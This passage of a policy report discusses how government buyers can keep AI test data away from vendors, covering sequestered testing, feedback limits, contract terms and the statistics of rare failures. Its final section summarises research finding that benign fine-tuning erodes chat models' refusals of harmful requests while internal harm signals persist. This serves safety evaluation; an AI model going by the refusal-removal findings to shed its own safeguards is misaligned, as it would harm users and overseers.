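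### Searching for near-copies

Withholding whole sites removes most near-copies, but a few may remain. The same convoy may appear at two sites on the same day, or someone may have saved one flight twice under different place names.

Comparing 12,000 test photographs with 48,000 training photographs means checking 576 million pairs. A computer can do this quickly with perceptual hashes. Staff then look at the closest pairs and decide which show the same scene.

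The army should search for matching photographs in the training and test sets before it releases anything, because it can then remove either copy. If a matching photograph was taken in a rare snowstorm, the army may want to keep it in the test set and remove it from the training set. Once the vendor has the training set, the army can only drop the photograph from the test set. If the vendor adds data, the army will have to search again.

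### Who should hold the test data

The Pentagon's manual would allow a trusted agent from the program office, but an agent who reports to the program manager will find it hard to refuse the manager's requests for more data. A better choice would be someone in a separate testing organisation, with a different superior and budget. This person should log everyone who opens the files and have the authority to refuse requests from both the vendor and the program office.

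The agent can also store the photographs and the labels in different places, so that nobody can take a usable copy of the test in one go. An NHS study by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, did this when comparing software products that look for eye damage caused by diabetes. Clinical staff put the images in a secure research environment, where the vendors' software could process them, and exported the human graders' verdicts to a separate location.

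A company that builds AI for customers should not be the custodian of test data for a competition it might want to enter. The AI company Faculty helped to build the NHS chest-scan database and, according to its *Accelerating the adoption of safe AI in the NHS*, also led the group that tested other developers' models on the hidden part. There is no sign that Faculty favoured anyone. A public log would also help to settle basic facts such as how many models were tested, since Faculty reports four and the NHS five.

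Complete independence is rare, because the buyer usually owns the data and often pays for the test. In the study by Rudnicka and colleagues, the eye images came from a screening program run by the NHS, which was one of the study's three funders. The researchers reduced the risk of pressure by publishing their methods separately and setting their standards in advance. They also reported how each product performed and listed the companies by name. A government tester could do the same, leaving out details that would help an enemy.

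### Running the software in a closed facility

The simplest way to test software is to send the vendor the photographs without the labels and ask for its answers, but the vendor's staff could then label the photographs by hand. NIST (2019) drafted rules for a test of software that recognises activities in video. Participants had to agree not to look through the test videos themselves, and they had to finish all training and tuning before running their systems on the videos. Such rules are worth having in a contract, but the tester can't easily check whether the vendor obeyed them.

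A later part of the same program removed most of the temptation. Under the plan from NIST (2019), developers submitted software that could run by itself, and NIST ran it on sequestered video using its own computers. For the truck software, the process could look like this:

1. The tester publishes the file formats and a few sample photographs from outside the test, so that the vendor can check that its software will run.
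2. The vendor delivers a finished version. The tester records its hash, so that everyone can later confirm which version took the test.
3. The tester runs it on a computer with no network connection, while the vendor's staff stay outside.
4. The tester takes out the results and wipes the computer, because the software may have saved copies of the photographs.

The facility has to protect the vendor too, since a company will not hand over its main product if a rival might get hold of it. In 2021, NHS England tested five COVID-19 models on its hidden chest scans, using a cloud environment designed to protect the developers' intellectual property. For each model, the testers assembled images it had not trained on and ran statistical tests they had chosen beforehand. They checked accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity and scanning equipment, then reported the results to the developers. NHS England's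 account gives no accuracy figures, so a hospital could not use it to tell which product worked best.

The eye-screening study was much more useful to a buyer. Its test set had 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits, and no vendor had trained on any of them. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, the companies could not enter the secure environment while their software was running. All eight products had the European CE mark for medical devices, yet they performed very differently. They detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed a referral, and six beat the 85% standard the NHS sets for human graders. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the patients with no sign of the disease.

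Rudnicka and colleagues based the size of their test on the rarest serious cases. They calculated that they needed 200,000 visits to compare how well each product detected the most advanced form of the disease in three ethnic groups. However, all the images came from one screening program in north-east London, so they are useful for studying differences between patients there but cannot show how much accuracy would vary from one program to another. The researchers checked that human graders in north-east and south-east London performed about equally well, at 96.3% and 96.7% on the most urgent cases. That is good evidence that the labels were of normal quality, but not that the software would work equally well elsewhere.

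### Separate staff at the airport-screening laboratory

A tester also needs to separate the people who help the vendor from those who judge its product. The Transportation Security Laboratory does this for the machines that look for explosives in airline luggage. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, as is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which buys the machines. A certified system for checked bags includes the detection software as well as the scanner, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). The director of the Transportation Security Laboratory told Congress that the government published its certification standard in 1992 and that the first machine passed in 1994 (Hallowell, 2008). The standard sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate, and a minimum speed.

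One branch of the Transportation Security Lab works with manufacturers during development. Its manager, Jason Stairs, says in Federal News Network's *Explosive discussion with the Transportation Security Lab’s Jason Stairs* that his staff "help the systems get ready". Another division runs the certification tests. Its director, Lee Spanier, told Federal News Network that it gives the "final exam" the TSA relies on when deciding what to buy.

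According to Baum (2012), a manufacturer first goes through readiness testing, receives feedback, and can improve its machine. It then delivers the machine for certification, sets it up, trains the operators and leaves. The stages up to the end of readiness testing can take from ten days to more than two years, and how long they take usually depends on the manufacturer rather than the government.

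Even when separate staff run the tests, the test material may overlap with the material used for development. DHS's *Transportation Security Laboratory* says that the laboratory also gives manufacturers access to real explosives, hidden in various ways, for developing their software. It does not explain how the laboratory keeps those samples apart from the ones it uses for certification. If the same explosive sat in the same type of suitcase during both development and certification, the software could pass by recognising the suitcase. The laboratory's separation of roles is a good model for AI testing, but a buyer that copies it should also ensure that the two groups never share data.

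### Limiting attempts and feedback

A vendor can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone, so the tester has to ration them. NIST has done this for years in its face recognition evaluations, in which companies submit software and NIST runs it on photographs they cannot see. Ngan (2021), a NIST staff member, described the part that tests software for judging photo quality as independent, sequestered and free of charge. The testing is also "black-box", meaning that NIST studies only the software's inputs and outputs.

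A developer may usually submit one version to NIST's face recognition test every four months. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this is to save computing power and to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), nobody could take part anonymously, and NIST published the results under the organisation's name. These rules make it harder for a company to try many versions and reveal only the best, as Meta could on LMArena.

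The limit slows the tuning but does not stop it, because a company that submits at every opportunity still gets three scores a year, or fifteen in five years. An army could, for example, allow two attempts per acceptance decision and then require new test photographs.

The tester also has to decide how much to tell the vendor about each attempt. MIDRC gives developers only summary results, not results for individual cases. NIST's video program used a compromise. According to Kitware, a software company that works on the program, the sequestered set was a 140-hour collection. Developers received overall scores for the full set, but scores for each type of activity only on video from cameras that also appeared in the public data. The more detailed scores therefore revealed little about the cameras developers had never seen. The drawback is that software trained on the public video had already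 been exposed to some of the places in the test.

An army could do something similar by reporting only the overall score on the hidden sites and reviewing individual mistakes on a separate set that it shares with the vendor. If the software fails in snow at the hidden sites, the army can tell the vendor so without revealing which photographs the software got wrong.

The tester can also ask the vendor to predict its score before each test, which takes almost no extra work. A vendor that expects 92% and gets 84% has probably overfitted its model to its own data or misunderstood the conditions of use.

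### Retiring and replacing test items

A test set loses value as vendors learn about it and as the world changes. An army may buy a new camera, or its opponents may start painting their trucks differently. The buyer so needs a steady supply of new test items. MIDRC sets aside part of each new group of cases that hospitals submit, according to *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*. The army could reserve for testing one in five of the new sites it photographs each year.

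Once the tester retires the old photographs, the vendor can use them for training, which gives the program office something in return for waiting.

Replacing the test can make scores hard to compare. Suppose the last accepted version of the software gets 90% on the old set and 86% on the new one. To find out why, the tester can run both sets through another company's model that has never been tested on either set. If that model's score also drops by four points, the new photographs are probably harder, and the army can consider adjusting the pass mark. If its score is the same on both sets, the vendor's tuning to the old set is the likelier explanation.

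### Using a shared testing service

Building a closed facility takes money and expertise, and a small agency may have neither. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, could eventually help. In the program's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute a data set that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models, which NIST runs on all the data sets. An agency that contributes its data learns how leading models perform on its task without showing the data to the companies.

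The service started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists a test on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) with 641 items, one on checking variations in human genomes with 10,000, and one on recognising emergencies in images with 3,000. The last is the most similar to the truck software. According to NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), its score weights errors, so a missed emergency can count for more than a false alarm. That is often more useful to a buyer than plain accuracy. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests but has not set dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

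AITE would not yet suit many defence purchases. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that NIST protects the data as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret, so an agency could not submit classified drone video. NIST also publishes the results, which an army may not want if they reveal a weakness. The document warns that scores on the present tests may not carry over to new data and tasks. An agency would therefore have to contribute its own data to learn much about its problem, and it should not contribute photographs from sites that already appear in its vendor's training data.

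### When vendors can choose whether to take part

Companies take part in AITE voluntarily, as they did in the two NHS exercises. In the eye-screening study, the researchers invited 25 companies and gave them 15 months to submit their software, but only eight did. Rudnicka and colleagues point out that some of the others may have stayed away because they feared poor results. The eight may therefore be better than the market as a whole. For the chest scans, NHS England's *New opportunity to test AI driven COVID-19 models on the largest database* compared the hidden data to an exam that pupils must not see beforehand, but developers could choose whether to have their models tested.

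Buyers can push vendors to take a voluntary test by making it a condition of sale. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that many public and private contracts either require a NIST face evaluation or treat it as a basic expectation. This gives companies a strong reason to take part in a formally voluntary program. Results from many products can also reveal problems that a single purchase would not. In December 2019, NIST published a study of how nearly 200 face recognition algorithms performed for different demographic groups.

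Relying on one tester is risky, though, because it may pause its tests. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* lists a report that NIST had paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade. A buyer whose contract depends on an outside test should decide in advance what happens if testing stops for a few months.

### What to put in the contract

In most AI purchases, the buyer's rights to test come from the contract. The contract for the truck software could include the following terms:

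- The army may withhold any data it chooses and does not have to say which sites they come from.
- The vendor must deliver a version that runs without a network connection, both for the first test and for every later update that the army wants to test.
- The vendor must list the sensor, place and date of all the photographs it trains on, including its own.
- The vendor gets a fixed number of attempts and receives only the results that the contract describes.
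- The army may replace the test photographs at any time, using an agreed method to keep the pass mark equally demanding.
- If the vendor receives test photographs by any route, it must report this, and the army may repeat the test with new ones before it pays.
- The army may share the results with other agencies and with Congress.

A vendor cannot inspect a secret test for mistakes, so it will reasonably want something in return. The labels on the NHS chest scans, for example, came from swab tests, which according to Cushnan and colleagues detect between 71% and 98% of infections. Some patients in the "negative" group were therefore infected, and software that correctly spotted the disease in their X-rays would have lost points.

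The contract can let a vendor that fails ask for a review. An expert whom both sides trust would check the labels on the photographs that the software got wrong and on a random sample of the ones it got right, because checking only the apparent mistakes could raise the score but never lower it. The expert would report how many labels were wrong without showing the vendor the photographs, and the tester would correct the score.

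## Is withholding data worth the cost when data are scarce and models change often?

The main drawback of a secret test set is that the vendor can't use the withheld photographs to improve its software. A program office may reasonably ask whether secrecy is worth that loss, and how any tester can keep up with a product that changes every month.

### How much accuracy the army gives up

For many models, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

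error = constant × (amount of data)^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* differs between tasks. Suppose it is 0.3 for the truck software, which would be wrong on 10% of new photographs if the vendor had the army's whole collection. Withholding 20% of the collection would multiply the error by 0.8^(−0.3), or 1.07, raising it to about 10.7%, or about seven more errors per thousand photographs. With an exponent of 0.1 the error would be 10.2%, and with 0.5 it would be 11.2%.

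The army can estimate the exponent by asking the vendor to train on a quarter, a half and all of the photographs it has. If the exponent is 0.3, each doubling of the number of photographs cuts the error by about a fifth. The estimate will be too optimistic if the withheld photographs differ from the rest, for example if they are the only ones taken in snow.

Rare objects are a harder problem. Suppose the army has only 50 photographs of a new fuel tanker and the same formula applies to tankers alone.

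| Photographs withheld | Left for training | Expected error on tankers | Margin of the test, at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10.0% | No test |
| 10 | 40 | 10.7% | ±19 points |
| 25 | 25 | 12.3% | ±12 points |
| 40 | 10 | 16.2% | ±9 points |

Withholding half the photographs makes the software noticeably worse at finding tankers, and the resulting test barely distinguishes an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. But the army may only need to know whether the software fails badly on tankers, and a few photographs are enough for that. Software that finds only half of all tankers has about a 5% chance of finding at least eight out of ten. Withholding ten photographs therefore provides a useful warning of failure and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Software that finds 90% of tankers would still miss three or more of the ten about 7% of the time, so the tester should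 treat a bad result as a reason to investigate.

### The case for sharing

Engineers who see only the score know that something is wrong but have to guess what. If the software is right on 84% of 2,000 photographs, it gets 320 wrong, and an engineer who can look at those 320 may notice within an hour that most show trucks under netting.

The Pentagon has also had bad experiences with keeping developers at a distance. Stanley told Congress that before Project Maven, the department often received products that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of how the Pentagon tests AI, points out that problems are cheapest to fix early. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, recommends involving testers from the start because developers refine these models continually.

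GAO reported in December 2025 that officials from nearly half of the eight weapons programs it reviewed said they had not consulted testers when planning the purchase. Staff at the Air Force Test Center said testers had historically not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so known faults went unrepaired in the meantime.

This is good evidence for bringing in testers early, but weaker evidence for giving vendors the acceptance test. Most of the information GAO wants shared, including the contractor's digital models of the weapon, would go from the contractor to the testers. Air Force testers said that negotiating for such data and models had sometimes taken an extra year. Testers can join a program on its first day and report faults every week while still keeping some photographs secret.

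One part of GAO's advice conflicts with keeping test data secret. GAO favours combining developmental and operational testing, so that results from the earlier tests can reduce testing at the end. This works well for an engine, which doesn't learn from its test runs. But software may have been trained on the photographs used in its developmental tests, so the army can't count those results towards acceptance.

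Delaying an update can also do harm. Suppose the army's present software misses 16% of trucks and a good update would miss only 10%. Holding the update back for a month of testing means a month of unnecessary misses. But suppose a bad update would miss 26%, and nobody would notice for six months. If each extra percentage point of misses for one month counts as one unit of harm, the test causes 6 units of harm when the update is good and prevents 60 when it is bad. The test is then worth the delay if more than one update in eleven is bad. If troops would notice the problem within a month, the test prevents only 10 units, and it is worth the delay only if more than three updates in eight are bad.

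### The 30-day target

Under its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War aims to put new models into use within 30 days of public release, and must treat that target as "a primary procurement criterion" when it buys models. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that the Pentagon may start choosing vendors partly by how often they update their products. Frequent updates also give a vendor more chances to pass a test by luck.

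The Pentagon was far from this pace in 2026. Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, and concludes that existing processes cannot meet the target. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, reported in June that ChatGPT would launch in early July. Both products arrived only on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). These launches are only indirect evidence about the target, because they added new suppliers, which probably takes longer than updating a model already in use.

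Secret test data probably had little to do with the delay. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the approval of ChatGPT to months of security testing, which is separate from measuring how often a model is wrong. An accuracy test can be quick if the tester has prepared it. At one second per photograph, the truck software would process 12,000 photographs in under four hours. Collecting and labelling the photographs takes much longer, but the army can do that before the new version exists.

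The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which took effect in June, requires national security agencies to make leading models available "without delay" and to test them rigorously. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Its published text gives no number of days for deployment, although Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe it as requiring deployment within a month. They are right that it neither names an office responsible for making sure models are reliable nor directs any money to that work.

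Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing backfires, because troops learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified and stop using it. This could happen, but GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May, according to Stanley, so many people are evidently willing to try such tools. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that troops will trust a fluent answer too much, which seems at least as likely. An accurate error rate would help with both problems.

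### The case for strict separation

The army can estimate how much withholding data raises the model's error, but it usually can't estimate the effect of a leak. In the example above, withholding a fifth of the data added 0.7 points to the error. In the earlier example of a leaked test, the score understated a 16% error by 4.5 points, and the army could work out that gap only if it knew how much had leaked.

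Knowing the true error rate is valuable even if the army still buys the software. Commanders who know that the software misses 16% of trucks can have a second analyst check the most important video, but if they think it misses 11%, they may assign that analyst to other work.

Withholding is also reversible. The army can give the vendor a withheld photograph at any time, but it can't make the vendor's engineers forget one they have studied. So if the army is unsure how many photographs it will need for testing, it should start by withholding more than it expects to need.

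The vendor may not lose the data for long. After the software passes, the vendor can train a final version on all the data, including the old test photographs. That version will probably be slightly better, but something could go wrong in the retraining, and nobody will have tested the result on unseen data. The tester should keep a few hundred photographs out of the retraining and use them to check the final version for serious faults.

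The case for withholding data from training is weakest when nobody will act on the test score. If a program office has already decided to field the software whatever the result, the army gains very little by withholding data and makes the software less accurate.

### Compromises and when they fail

One compromise, from the Pentagon manual, is to use both a shared test set and a secret one. This works well with thousands of photographs but poorly with 50 tankers, because the army would have to divide them among training, the shared set and the secret set. It also fails if a program office in a hurry accepts the software based on its score on the shared set alone.

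Releasing the secret photographs after each round only delays the vendor's use of them. Suppose the army has 10,000 photographs for training and collects 2,000 more each year, which it uses for one year's test and then releases. In the first year the vendor has 10,000 of the 12,000 photographs, so an error rate that would have been 10% with all of them rises to about 10.6%. This increase shrinks as the archive grows. But if an opponent has just started using a new kind of camouflage, this year's photographs are the ones the vendor most needs. If the army wants companies to compete for the next contract, it also has to release the photographs to all of them.

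The army can collect new photographs for a test. A vendor that has already finished training cannot have used them, although they may still resemble its training data if they show familiar sites. The June memorandum calls for plans for an AI test range, which could supply such photographs if Congress pays for it. A range can provide trucks in snow, but it can't reproduce everything an enemy will do.

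Synthetic data can cover conditions that are hard to photograph. The Army's test command told GAO that it uses digital models of its vehicle ranges to simulate weather that may not occur during a real test. The tester should first photograph some real scenes, recreate them in the simulator, and check that the software scores about the same on both. That check isn't possible for conditions nobody has photographed. A vendor with the same simulator can also train on as many similar pictures as it likes. CNAS recommends giving testers and contractors common simulation tools, which would save money but make this problem more likely. The tester would then need to keep its choice of scenes secret and include real photographs.

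When examples are very scarce, the tester can use each one for both training and testing, in different versions of the model. It divides the 50 tanker photographs into five groups of ten. The vendor's training program runs five times on a government computer, leaving out a different group each time, and the tester scores each version on the group left out of its training. Each version trains on 40 photographs, and the five together produce 50 test results, with a margin of roughly 8 points. This technique, called cross-validation, is practical for fine-tuning a small model but probably not for training a large one from scratch. It fails if the vendor's engineers have already seen the photographs, because they may have designed the program around them.

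### Watching the system in use

An agency can monitor a system after deployment instead of testing everything beforehand. Courtney recommends automatic monitoring of all fielded AI, with quarterly reviews for the Pentagon's main AI projects. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems also supports continuous testing. Monitoring tests the system under real conditions and doesn't require withholding training data from the vendor.

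Automatic monitoring may show that the truck-detection software is raising half as many alerts as last month, but somebody still has to watch the video to count the trucks it missed.

Measuring how many objects the software misses takes a lot of watching when the objects are rare. Suppose a month of drone video contains 100,000 ten-second clips, and 1,000 of them show a truck. The software finds 900 and misses 100. To find the missed trucks, analysts have to search about 99,000 clips that raised no alert, and only about one in a thousand of those shows a truck. If they watch 10,000 of these clips, which takes 28 hours, they can expect to find about ten. They could then say only that the software misses between 5% and 17% of trucks. A prepared test set with 1,000 photographs of trucks would give a margin of about two percentage points either way.

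Monitoring also finds a fault only after the system has made mistakes. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that summarises travel rules, but much less so for software that helps to choose targets. Monitoring can still supply data for later tests if the agency sets aside some of the failures, including accident records for safety tests, before the vendor receives the rest.

### When the model changes every month

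An army that tested every monthly update on entirely new photographs would soon run out of them. With eight new sites per test, the army would need 96 test sites a year. If it reserved one new site in five for testing, it would have to photograph 480 sites a year to get that many.

It can avoid this if it runs the software on its own computers and tells the vendor very little. Suppose the tester uses the same 2,000 secret photographs every month and reports only "pass" or "fail". Each result can lead the vendor to one of two next versions, so there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 versions it could submit in a year. Because the vendor's plans fix all of these versions in advance, the earlier Hoeffding formula applies. With 95% confidence, no score during the year will be off by more than 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a single version. If the tester reports exact scores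 instead, the limit rises to about 15 points.

These are worst cases, and real errors would probably be much smaller. The calculation assumes that the photographs are independent and that the vendor learns nothing else about them. The army still needs new photographs when seasons, cameras or opponents change, because the calculation can't correct for those changes.

Reusing a test has an advantage too, because it measures change between versions more precisely. Suppose the army tests two versions on the same 2,000 photographs, and on only 4% of them is one version right and the other wrong. It can then measure the difference in accuracy to within about 0.9 points. With a different set of 2,000 photographs for each version, the margin would be about 1.9 points. A tester could therefore keep one secret set for comparing versions and add a smaller new set every few months to check whether the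 old one has become misleading.

None of this works for a chatbot that runs on the vendor's servers. Unless the agency trusts the vendor to delete the test questions, it needs new questions for each update. Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within two points takes about 860 independent questions, or more than 10,000 a year for monthly tests. If writing and checking a question takes half an hour, that is full-time work for about three people. A small agency probably could not afford this, but the Pentagon could for a few important tasks, especially since it can give all its vendors the same questions in the same week.

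Scarce data and frequent updates often affect different products, so the conflict is less severe than it first appears. The truck software needs the army's photographs, but the army can decide when to install a new version. A commercial chatbot may change every month, but if its maker doesn't train on government data, withholding test questions doesn't reduce its training data. An agency faces both problems when it fine-tunes each new commercial model on its own small collection.

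A tester can also match the effort to the risk. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated check for administrative chatbots, a 15-day review for products such as logistics software that another service has already certified, and the manual's full process for targeting and weapons. This would save the most time on products whose mistakes usually matter least. But vendors would soon learn what a standard automated check contains, so even the 72-hour check needs some questions that change. Someone also has to notice when staff start using an administrative chatbot for military planning, because that use would need a fuller review.

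### What evidence would settle the argument

People who favour sharing and people who favour separation mostly agree on the goal of software that works, but disagree about several facts that an agency could measure.

| Question | Answer that favours sharing | Answer that favours separation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would the withheld data improve the product? | A lot | A little | Train with and without last year's test data, then compare the results on new data |
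| How much do vendors' scores fall on unseen data? | Hardly at all | By several points | Score every product on both the shared set and a secret set of equal difficulty |
| How often does an update make the product worse? | Rarely | Often | Run every version on the same secret set |
| How quickly do users notice a serious fault? | Within days | After months, or never | Search random samples of the system's work for missed errors |
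| How much delay does secrecy cause? | Weeks | Hours | Record separately the time spent on security checks, collecting data, running tests and repairs |

There is little public evidence on any of these questions for government AI. On the last question, the Pentagon and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for weapons delays in a draft of its December report. GAO replied that it had not meant to blame testing, and clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late.

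Whether withholding data is worthwhile probably depends on the product. A vendor may find faults much faster if it can see its failures. An agency could check this by sharing the photographs for a random half of the faults it finds and only written descriptions of the rest. If tests on new photographs show that the vendor repaired both halves equally well, the agency has little reason to share the original ones.

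## Does a clean test set show that a system is safe?

A test set that no vendor has seen gives a fair estimate of how often a system is right. A safety property, by contrast, states what a system must not do, or what it must do when something goes wrong. For example, the truck software must not label an ambulance as a truck, and it must warn the analyst if the video feed freezes. Software that is right on 95% of test photographs can still break both rules, because the photographs may include few ambulances and no frozen video.

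### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a tester runs the software on 3,000 photographs of ambulances, and the software labels none of them as a truck. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because software that mislabels an average of one ambulance in 10,000 as a truck would have about a 74% chance of getting the same result.

To work out what the result does rule out, let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester then finds the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

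(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, 3/*n* is 0.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the software fails on fewer than one ambulance in a thousand.

Suppose the vendor had trained on 1,200 of the photographs, or 40%. The software would probably pass those however badly it handled new ambulances, so they provide no evidence that it is safe. That leaves 1,800 useful trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/1,800, or 0.17%. In a test of average accuracy, a leak raises the score, and a suspicious tester may notice. Here, the army sees no failures in 3,000 trials whether or not there was a leak.

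If the software fails, the tester can replace the 3 in the formula with 4.7 for one failure or 6.3 for two.

| Failures seen | Highest plausible rate, all 3,000 trials valid | Highest plausible rate, 1,200 trials leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.35% |

Even the best of these figures may not be good enough. If the army's drones film 200 ambulances a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means an average of one mislabelled ambulance every five days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Nobody has three million independent photographs of ambulances, although the computer could process that many in five weeks. If photographs from the same sites are so alike that the design effect is 5, the original 3,000 count as only 600 independent ones, and the test can show only that the failure rate is below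 0.5%.

### Opponents and the worst case

The rule of three also assumes that the test resembles the conditions of use. An opponent can make sure that it doesn't.

Suppose one camouflage pattern always makes the software miss a truck, but only one truck in 100,000 has it. A random test with 3,000 trucks has about a 3% chance of including even one truck with the pattern. The test result is correct for the trucks that exist at the time, but if the opponent discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the software will miss them all.

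The tester therefore needs people who try to make the software fail and who have as much time and access as a real opponent might have. They can find weaknesses that random testing would almost never reach. But their search doesn't produce a failure rate, because they choose the cases. If they find nothing after a month, the army knows only that those people couldn't make the software fail in that time.

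An average score also doesn't show how failures are grouped. Suppose two products each mislabel one ambulance in 2,000. One does so at random, while the other mislabels every ambulance in one city on the day after a snowfall. Analysts would probably catch the first product's occasional mistakes, but the second could cause a disaster in one afternoon.

### What should the buyer do with accident records?

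Records of accidents and near misses pose the same problem as the trucks missed in snow, since the vendor needs them to repair the software and the tester needs them to check the repair. Withholding these records is more serious because it can leave people exposed to a danger the army knows about.

Dividing the records by cause can show more than the random split the army used for its snowy photographs. Suppose the army has 120 records in which the software labelled an ambulance as a truck or fell just short of the confidence at which it reports a truck. Staff keep all the records of one event together, sort the events by cause, and divide them as follows.

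| Cause | Records | Given to the vendor | Kept for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross hidden by mud or snow | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Low sun and long shadows | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Ambulance parked among trucks | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Smoke or dust | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The first three rows test whether the vendor has fixed faults it knows about. The last row tests whether the fixes also help with a cause the vendor has never seen, which is the closest the army can get to testing for accidents that haven't happened yet.

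Suppose the retrained software fails on one of the 36 records from the first three groups and on 7 of the 12 with smoke. The vendor has largely fixed the known causes, but the software has not learned to recognise ambulances in general. The army should expect failures from other unknown causes too. With only 12 records, the failure rate in smoke could be from about 28% to 85%, but even 28% is alarming.

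The army should then give the vendor the smoke records before any troops use the new version. It can test the repair by filming ambulances in smoke on a range. If an older version is already in use and people are at risk, the army should give the vendor all the records immediately.

Like the ten photographs of tankers, these small groups can reveal a serious fault but cannot show that failures are now rare. The system could pass all 12 records with low sun and still have a failure rate of up to 22% in such light. The records also come from situations in which an earlier version failed, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

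Sorting by cause takes judgement as well. If the software relies on seeing a red cross, mud and smoke may cause the same fault by hiding it, and the smoke group would be less of a surprise than the army thinks. An engineer who understands the software but doesn't work for the vendor should help with the sorting.

### Fine-tuning can undo earlier safety work

Vendors of language models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and then test whether they do. An agency that buys such a model may receive many good test results. If the vendor then fine-tunes the model on the agency's data, those results come from an earlier version than the one the agency uses.

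Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment on this question, described in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with publicly available weights, using five harmless data sets. Three contained general instructions with answers, such as everyday questions or coding tasks, and the other two contained school mathematics and medical exam questions. They trained most versions on only 1,600 examples, using LoRA, a method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used two other language models to judge the answers.

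In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The table shows four of the models, fine-tuned with LoRA.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After fine-tuning that weakened refusal | After fine-tuning that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
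| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

The original Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 ordinary instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. Retraining the whole model did more damage than LoRA, and the fully retrained Llama versions answered 54% to 84% of the harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the damage sometimes peaked after as few as 100 examples.

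Training on general instructions did most of the harm. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly left refusals intact, with OLMo-2-13B as the one exception. But narrow technical data can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same set of mathematics problems, in a test that included the same Llama model. The two experiments differed in details that evidently affect the outcome. Even in the study by Cao and colleagues, three runs that differed only in their random starting point gave results up to 26 points apart, so a good result from one run is weak evidence about the next.

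The same study shows why looking inside a model may not be enough. The researchers built a simple detector that used the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the request, the detector worked as well after fine-tuning as before, even in versions of the model that answered most of the harmful requests. The model's internal activity still indicated that a request was harmful, but this no longer reliably led to a refusal. A tester who checked only whether the model could distinguish harmful requests would have found nothing wrong.

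These models had at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the figures may not apply to those. Refusing harmful requests from public lists is also only one kind of safety. An army may want a planning chatbot to answer questions about explosives that a public chatbot should refuse, but the army should choose which refusals to remove. Fine-tuning on supply records can remove others that nobody meant to change.

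### Narrow training with broad effects

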